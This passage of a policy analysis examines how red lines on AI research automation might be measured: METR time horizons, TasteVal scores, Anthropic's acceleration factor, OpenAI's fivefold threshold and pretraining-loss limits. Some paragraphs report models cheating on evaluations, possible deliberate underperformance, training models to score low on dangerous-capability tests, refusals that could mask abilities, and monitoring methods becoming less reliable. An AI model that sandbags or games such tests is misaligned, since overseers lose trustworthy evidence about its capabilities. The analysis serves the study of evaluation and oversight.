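In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much these weaknesses matter by rerunning the calculation with allowances for uncertain human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts,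 which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Doubling an AI's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

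### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on November 20, reports the main finding in its title and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR tested publicly available models. It added tasks far longer than any in the original set, with estimates of how long they would take a human, and a group of open-ended tasks that require judgement.

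The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information's reporting, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40, but the models had reached roughly 40 hours with a month of the year left.

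Models did worse on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of its own researchers' job, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal's article says no model cleared the bar. A grade that readers can interpret as either a narrow pass or a failure would be a poor trigger for a halt.

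The update added long tasks and judgement tasks. The long tasks have clear answers, but their lengths are uncertain because METR had to estimate how long people would need. The judgement tasks are closer to a senior researcher's work, but people must grade them, and graders can disagree. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

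### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A model can do badly on a research task because of poor ideas or poor code. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure the ideas separately. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the experiment code, runs it on a single chip and sends back a report. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

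The eight tasks include choosing data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked with the same coding model and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

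The main score is the expert's computing time divided by the computing time a model needs to match the expert's final score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, the model gets 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models six times on each task. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did on average.

The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly more efficient than the best experts or more than four times as efficient. The baseline also depends on which experts took part. Each task had an average of three, so adding one brilliant expert could lower every model's score without any change in the models.

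TasteVal also produced two different trends from the same runs. The best models' advantage, measured by computing time, has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before. Their performance relative to the experts, measured by the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A company that drew its line at twice today's level would reach it in about three months by the first measure and in more than a year by the second.

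The engineer in the previous section kept the job of choosing experiments for herself. TasteVal suggests that a model can now do much of that job well if someone has already chosen the problem and results come back quickly. It doesn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving. An Anthropic test comes closer to measuring this by having models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with the test's answers only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about 9 points in either direction, so the test can distinguish only a few levels of ability between random guessing and expert judgment.

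### When the score and the ability come apart

Saturation is the best documented problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for AI research. The tests therefore no longer helped show that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, and Anthropic relied mainly on its small staff survey. As with the biology tests, passing did not show that the model had crossed the threshold either.

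Jaffe and Sherburn tried to avoid this by choosing tasks where the best possible result is far beyond what experts achieve. That should keep TasteVal useful for longer, but it doesn't make the tasks more like real research.

Most tests use self-contained tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. Lee points out that tasks at work depend on one another and on other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned them than on METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success from a capability index and compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same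 models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure would be about 12 minutes.

The true gap is probably smaller than that, because staff sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If a quarter of requests were impossible, no model could succeed on 80% of them, however short they were. Naam lists this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the other two companies'. But other evidence also points to a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen,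 2026) reports that the early answer from another Epoch test is "No".

Tidy tasks tend to make a model look more capable than it is in real work. A model can also look less capable than it is if testers don't get its best performance. Jaffe and Sherburn think Opus 5.5 might do substantially better if they spent as much on its attempts as on the experts'. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model, Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks, and the researchers treated the refusals as missing data. That is reasonable when comparing models, but in a test for a red line, a refusal could hide the ability being tested, so the company would have to supply a version that doesn't refuse. Testers may also have too little time. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and used five tasks.

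A model might even do badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the review also found many cases of cheating. Cheating raises a score, so testers have to check whether a score is too high as well as too low.

Finally, companies can train towards the test, often without meaning to cheat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these areas, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones during training. A time horizon built from checkable software tasks measures the kind of work this training improves most.

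If a high score would trigger a halt, a company has an incentive to make its model score low instead of high. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to find out how easily a developer could train a model to do worse on a test for dangerous abilities without anyone noticing. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to train a model to score either higher or lower, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn have not released theirs. But the secrecy also means the public can't judge whether the tasks are a fair sample of AI research.

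### A halt at two months

Critics of OpenAI's Critical level have proposed replacing it with a test score. Under their proposal, OpenAI would halt when METR's 50% time horizon passed two months, and an independent body would decide whether it had. The critics chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that would be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They admit the number is somewhat arbitrary.

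The proposal has several strengths. Unlike OpenAI's own indicators, it rests on a published method with several years of results. Everyone can watch the horizon approach the line and prepare for it. The halt would come before models surpassed the best researchers, and nobody would have to work out how much of a company's progress was due to AI. "Two months" is also easy to remember, which makes it a good focal point.

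A two-month threshold could mean about 320 hours of full-time work or 1,440 hours on the calendar. The natural reading is 320, because METR counts working time. The rule must also specify how to handle uncertainty. A cautious body would order a halt once the upper end of the confidence interval passed 320 hours, because it could no longer rule the ability out. A body that wanted proof would wait until the lower end did. The table shows how much these choices matter if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours and the interval keeps the proportions it had for Opus 4.6.

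| What triggers the halt | METR's central estimate at that point | Time after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval passes 320 hours | About 58 hours | 2 months |
| Central estimate passes 320 hours | 320 hours | 11 months |
| Lower end of the interval passes 320 hours | About 725 hours | 15 months |
| Central estimate passes 1,440 hours | 1,440 hours | 19 months |

More long tasks would narrow the interval. Timing three people on each of ten 320-hour tasks and ten 640-hour tasks would cost $1.44 million at $50 an hour, which is little for this industry. Time is the tighter constraint, because a 640-hour task takes a person 16 weeks of full-time work, and at the present rate the horizon doubles in just under 16 weeks. The independent body could still finish before models reached the line if it started now, recruited 60 experts, and had few failed attempts to replace.

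Even then, it would have timed only two-month tasks that a computer can score. A NeurIPS paper is different because its author has to find a question worth asking and persuade reviewers that the answer matters. None of the test designs that models produced in 2026 were useful to METR's staff, although the same models could finish week-long software tasks. A model could therefore pass the two-month line and still be unable to write the paper that the line stands for. If the body used real research projects instead, experts would have to grade them, and the result would again depend on their judgement.

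The body would also have to test every relevant model. METR tests models voluntarily, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. The body would need rules for changing the tasks, too. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for the 14 models it re-tested changed somewhat, though METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that they generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. For a model near the line, a change of that size could start or end a halt.

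Present methods could not measure a two-month horizon with any precision, but they can show that a model is well short of one. Opus 4.6 clearly was, since the upper limit on its horizon was 66 hours. On the assumptions in the table, METR's test would no longer clearly rule out a two-month horizon from about January 2027, and it would not clearly show that a model had reached one until early 2028.

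## Can the speed of AI progress mark the line?

If AI takes over much of a developer's AI research, the developer's models should start to improve faster, regardless of their test scores. Speed also causes adaptation lag, so a red line based on speed tracks the danger more directly than one based on time horizon, and it doesn't require agreement on how to count an engineer's hours. The measure is the acceleration factor, the current speed of AI progress divided by its speed in a baseline period. Anthropic has set its line at a factor of two. In August 2026, it said publicly that it hadn't reached the line. In November, it told investors that it might do so soon, and that same week a METR employee argued that it already had.

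### What Anthropic's line requires

Anthropic's acceleration line, as revised in July 2026, has four conditions. Progress must be double the fastest pace sustained over three model generations before AI contributed significantly, and double the pace expected without AI. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, with no limit on how far ahead it may look. It also needs to find only that a large role for automation is plausible, which is a low standard of proof. Both details make the line easier to cross. But Anthropic names no index for measuring progress in "aggregate capabilities", so two people who accept every condition can still get different speeds from the same models.

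### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion, but not the evidence for it. METR had doubts about the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field.

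In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic now saw signs that research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

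METR also read the private version, which was less firm. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since no method for measuring the speed of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

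METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. METR calls the factor of two an early warning threshold, although Anthropic has no higher line for automated research.

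METR published its own assessment of Anthropic the same day, concluding that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

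Also that week, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale, adding new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company selling shares has good legal reasons to warn investors early about anything that might go wrong, so this is not an admission that it had crossed the line. But the statement fits poorly with a policy under which an expected doubling counts. If Anthropic expected to meet the threshold within months, it had arguably already met it, and only the word "may" keeps the prospectus from implying that.

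The next day, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, replied for Anthropic. According to Brinsa, he wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also gave commercial reasons for withholding much of the evidence. His reply doesn't establish whether the line has been crossed.

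### How a capability index gives a speed

Models saturate benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow several years of progress on a single one. A capability index joins many overlapping benchmarks into one scale. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that every model has a capability C, that every benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the two predict the model's score:

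expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models become more capable. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the models' actual scores. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. A model at 180 would score 95%, and one at 190 would score 98%. Ten points of capability therefore add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the benchmark but only 3 near the ceiling. Once models reach the ceiling, a few badly written questions can greatly change a model's estimated capability. This weakens the most recent part of Anthropic's trend in particular, because METR found that the company's benchmarks were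 increasingly saturated.

The scale has no natural zero, so calling a model at 160 twice as capable as one at 80 is meaningless. Analysts compare slopes instead. They plot each model's capability against its date, fit one straight line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR could include models Anthropic had never released, and it had the date each became available to most employees.

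dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR estimated that this was 1.9 times the earlier slope, which would make the earlier slope about 15 points a year. In one year at the new speed, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress as in two years at the old one.

The 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is wide for a line at 2. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the shape of the scale. If the interval keeps the same proportions, METR's central estimate would have to be above about 2.5 for the whole interval to be above 2, and below about 1.4 for the whole interval to be below 2. Between those values, the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the line.

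The shape of the scale affected METR's estimate more than noise in the scores did. The formula assumes a particular spread of task difficulty within a benchmark. Going from 95% to 98% takes a big advance in ability if the benchmark includes a few extremely hard tasks, but a small one if its hardest tasks are only slightly harder than the rest. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

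For example, suppose three models are released a year apart, and the same task results are scored on three different scales. On the first scale the models score 120, 135 and 164, so progress speeds up from 15 points a year to 29, a factor of 1.9. Using a scale that gives less credit near the ceiling changes the third model's score to 152 and the factor to 1.1. Using one that gives more credit there changes the score to 178 and the factor to 2.9.

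Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic would have been well short of the line if a policy had specified the all-developer estimate in advance.

The index also doesn't measure exactly what the policy names. METR's evidence is mainly about tasks with clear answers, while "aggregate capabilities" could include the open-ended work on which models do worse. Someone at Anthropic could accept the figure of 1.9 and still argue that aggregate capabilities had improved by less.

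### A baseline off by less than a point

Anthropic's current speed of 29 index points a year is at least double the baseline if the baseline is 14.5 or lower. METR's main analysis implies a baseline of about 15.3, so whether the pace has doubled depends on a difference of less than one point a year. For comparison, dprkay noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between pairs of models that seem to be versions of the same underlying model.

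METR's baseline also differs from the policy's, and small adjustments to it could put Anthropic on either side of its line. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly, whereas METR used the nineteen months up to October 2025. By late 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI had made the company's progress 10% faster during METR's baseline period. The pace without AI would then have been about 13.9 points a year, and the factor would be 2.1. But METR also warned that the period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company had once kept up 17 points a year for three model generations, another hypothetical figure, the factor would be 1.7.

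People who repeated METR's finding changed its baseline without saying so. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra compared the latest year with the year before. Taken literally, AP's version compares November 2026 with a time when the acceleration had just begun. These differences don't mislead anyone about the broad picture, but a numerical red line needs a baseline that newspapers can report correctly.

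### A steeper line or a single jump

A developer can also make one large advance and then continue at its previous speed. Suppose capability normally rises by 15 points a year, and one much bigger model adds another 10 points at once. Progress that year is 25 points, which looks like a 1.7-fold speedup, although the speed was the same before and after the jump. Such a jump shouldn't count under Anthropic's fourth condition, because it gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

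Claude Mythos, the first of a family of models above Anthropic's Opus line, could have been such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the unreleased models rule out a step at Mythos with no other change in the rate, though people who looked only at released models could reasonably see one. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up rose as it added models, from 1.5 or more in the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later report for a Haiku model. METR reached 1.9 after including further internal models.

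The unreleased models make it less plausible that there was a jump with no lasting change in speed, but a jump followed by a moderate acceleration still fits. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and an acceleration, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, raised this factor to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the factor is now about 2 but was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026.

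More models would help separate these explanations, but each takes months to arrive. Sixteen weeks passed between July 15, the date of the models in the August report, and METR's verdict that they had plausibly crossed the line. At double speed, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about 32 weeks at the old pace, so by November the question of whether the July models had crossed the line was mostly of historical interest.

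### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Anthropic's policy excludes acceleration from causes other than AI, so applying it requires an estimate of how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration, but hiring, better research ideas and changes in training methods remain possible causes. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR presented that estimate as a guess with substantial uncertainty, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls it tentative.

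Anthropic's researchers had no common view. According to dprkay, METR quoted eleven of them. One named hiring as the biggest factor, and another called it one of the two biggest. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another cause in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's progress shows no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. So Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from reasoning training a year later.

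This is a serious alternative explanation for late 2025, and METR partly concedes it by giving other factors a large role at the start. It is less convincing for October 2026, where METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't examine. If a new training method is the cause, Anthropic's line should be steeper but fairly straight, as nostalgebraist sees at OpenAI after 2024. If AI is driving the research and each model helps more than the last, the line should keep getting steeper. Another year of models would distinguish these explanations better than more argument about the current data.

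The exact share hardly matters for the policy's third condition. With a share of 80%, automation could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and most people would say the same of 50%. But the share matters a great deal for the second condition, which compares Anthropic's progress with what the company would expect without AI.

Suppose progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI the company would be moving at 1.18 times the old pace. Its actual pace is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 times its pace without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old pace to be double the pace without AI. Cotra's summary of the threshold compares current progress only with the historical pace. If the second condition means what it appears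 to mean, METR's central figures don't meet it.

The table collects the answers that follow from these choices.

| Choice | Acceleration factor | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | No, but it rounds to 2 |
| METR's main index analysis | 1.9 | No |
| Lower end of its 95% interval | 1.5 | No |
| Upper end of its 95% interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | No |
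| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | Yes |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | No |
| A jump at Mythos allowed for (dprkay) | 1.63 | No |
| METR's overall judgement, using evidence withheld from the public | About 2 | On the line |
| Compared with the pace expected without AI, if AI's share is 80% | About 1.6 | No |

The answer in most rows is no, but the rows shouldn't be given equal weight, because METR based its overall judgement on evidence it found more informative than the index. Cotra's reading is fair if "double" allows for rounding and the historical comparison is the right one to use. Anthropic's "not yet" in August was also defensible, though it conveyed more confidence than the private report did. All the estimates are at least 1 and well below 5, which suggests that Anthropic has probably sped up and shows that it has not reached the fivefold pace in OpenAI's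 policy. The evidence isn't precise enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed a line at exactly 2.

### Twelve times at the desk, twice in the models

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up. That could be real even if the company's models are improving only twice as fast, because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

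A simple formula shows how much less progress can speed up than labour does. Suppose the speed of progress equals the speed of researchers' labour raised to some power p. If labour 12 times as fast makes progress twice as fast, then 12^p = 2 and p is about 0.28. This value is only illustrative, because the polls are loose evidence and METR's factor of 2 is uncertain. A factor of 1.3 would make p about 0.11, and a factor of 3 would make it about 0.44.

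| Speed of researchers' labour | Speed of AI progress if p = 0.28 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 2 times |
| 50 times | 3 times |
| 320 times | 5 times |

Cotra explains why the power might be so low. AI capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. AI researchers can speed up only the algorithms, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If the two normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

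Finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour. To find improvements 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute, researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner and need still more labour to keep up the new pace, so Cotra estimates that they would need roughly 10 times as much labour in total.

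She notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her 10 depends on the factor of two that it seems to confirm. If overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, the same calculation, with algorithms and compute contributing equally, would require labour to be about 3 times as fast, before allowing for harder ideas.

By 10 times, Cotra also means something stricter than ten times as many researchers. She means a researcher who lives through ten days for every day outside, and who does everything faster, including reading, thinking and talking. Ten researchers don't get ten times as much done as one, because they have to coordinate and many tasks must happen in sequence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the same strict meaning to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's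 staff reported in the spring. For the gain to be that large, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and having no AI but counting every hour its staff worked as four. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

A company would therefore cross a line set by how fast its staff feel they work long before one set by how fast its models improve. On the illustration's figures, if its researchers became four times as fast, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, halfway to the doubling that marks Anthropic's line. The greater concern for safety is that a company that looks only at its models' progress could miss how far it depends on AI, because AI may already be doing the work of many extra researchers by the time progress has doubled.

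The fourth condition concerns what happens next. Cotra thinks the effect could compound quickly, because better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

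The same calculations give reasons for doubt. If p stays near 0.28, researchers would have to go from working 12 times as fast to about 50 times as fast to raise progress from 2 to 3 times the old pace. Running the agents is also getting expensive. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its users at the 90th percentile of usage were each using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, double the amount five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes untenable. Reinforcement learning may already take so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. These limits could slow the acceleration without reversing it, which would leave Anthropic's fourth condition unmet while its models kept improving at twice the old pace.

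### Testing OpenAI's fivefold line

OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level, five times the pace of 2024 for several months, avoids some of this trouble because the number is much larger. At METR's level of precision, a central estimate of 5 would have an interval of roughly 4 to 7, so even the low end would be an extraordinary speedup.

The drawback is that OpenAI could make a lot of progress before confirming that it had crossed the line. If "several months" means six, that progress would equal 2.5 years at its 2024 pace. At four weeks per generation, as in OpenAI's example, the company would build six successive generations, each as far ahead of the last as o3 was ahead of o1, before it had to stop under this indicator.

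| How long the pace must last | Progress made meanwhile, at 2 times | At 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2 years 6 months |
| 12 months | 2 years | 5 years |

Critics who call the test too late are therefore right about the half that measures speed-up. OpenAI's leading indicator, the superhuman research-scientist agent, should come earlier. But without a named test for such an agent, the company and outsiders could disagree about whether one exists until the fivefold speed-up resolves the question. By then, the progress the line was meant to prevent would already have happened.

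Even the fixed baseline of 2024, which looks like the best part of OpenAI's wording, is ambiguous. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed partway through that year, so five times the pace of late 2024 would be about ten times the pace of early 2024. OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3, comes from the faster part of the year, which suggests using the late-2024 pace and therefore the higher threshold. A company that wanted to postpone the halt would have good grounds for choosing that threshold.

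Lowering the factor would shorten the wait but bring back the uncertainty seen in Anthropic's case. At double speed, six months of confirmation would allow only a year's worth of progress, but after a full year of data METR could not tell from the index whether Anthropic's factor was closer to 1.5 or 2.8. A company that wants to avoid both delay and uncertainty has to use something it can measure before a new model is finished.

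## Could limits on training loss or compute replace a capability line?

Developers already record, for their own purposes, how much computing power a model has used during training and how well it predicts text. A red line based on either number would avoid disputes over what a model can do and how fast the company would be progressing without AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Other researchers would rather limit the computing power a company may use to make its models more capable.

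### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for doing tasks well, such as solving scientific problems or writing code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. To calculate it, testers give the model N tokens of text that it did not see in training:

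loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. If the text is the code fragment "for i in range" and the model gave its four tokens probabilities of 25%, 50%, 90% and 80%, the loss is 0.60 and the perplexity is 1.83. The model was therefore about as uncertain as someone choosing among 1.83 equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions. Since loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

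Pretraining consists of reducing training loss, so every developer tracks it from the first day of a run. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers, though, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% on each of two yes-or-no questions gets both right, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answers 99% and 49% gets only one right, but its average loss is 0.36 because its high confidence on the first question brings the average down. This effect matters less when loss is averaged over millions of tokens, but it is still a reason not to read much into small differences in loss.

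### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki set out his proposal on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's loss figures with it. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model, and measure how well each predicts code it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stands.

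Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that the model gained by learning to predict text, so surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim (2026), quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model at that level gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o. He does not know what the new capabilities will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less reliable.

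Developers would therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The measure works the same however much of the research AI does, so nobody would have to decide how much of a company's acceleration is due to AI, a judgement that Anthropic's line depends on.

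*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named. One is that companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page of code equally well, and the values of −ln p for the page add up to 900 for each model. If one company's software splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second company appears to have reached Pachocki's window, although the models are equally good. Davidmanheim points out that this would happen to Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Several defenders of the proposal replied that it was not yet a specific rule and that adjusting for tokens was easy.

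They are probably right about the adjustment. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference in this example, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily build a shared set of test texts. But a company's own curve may have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that its graph does not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the graph's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

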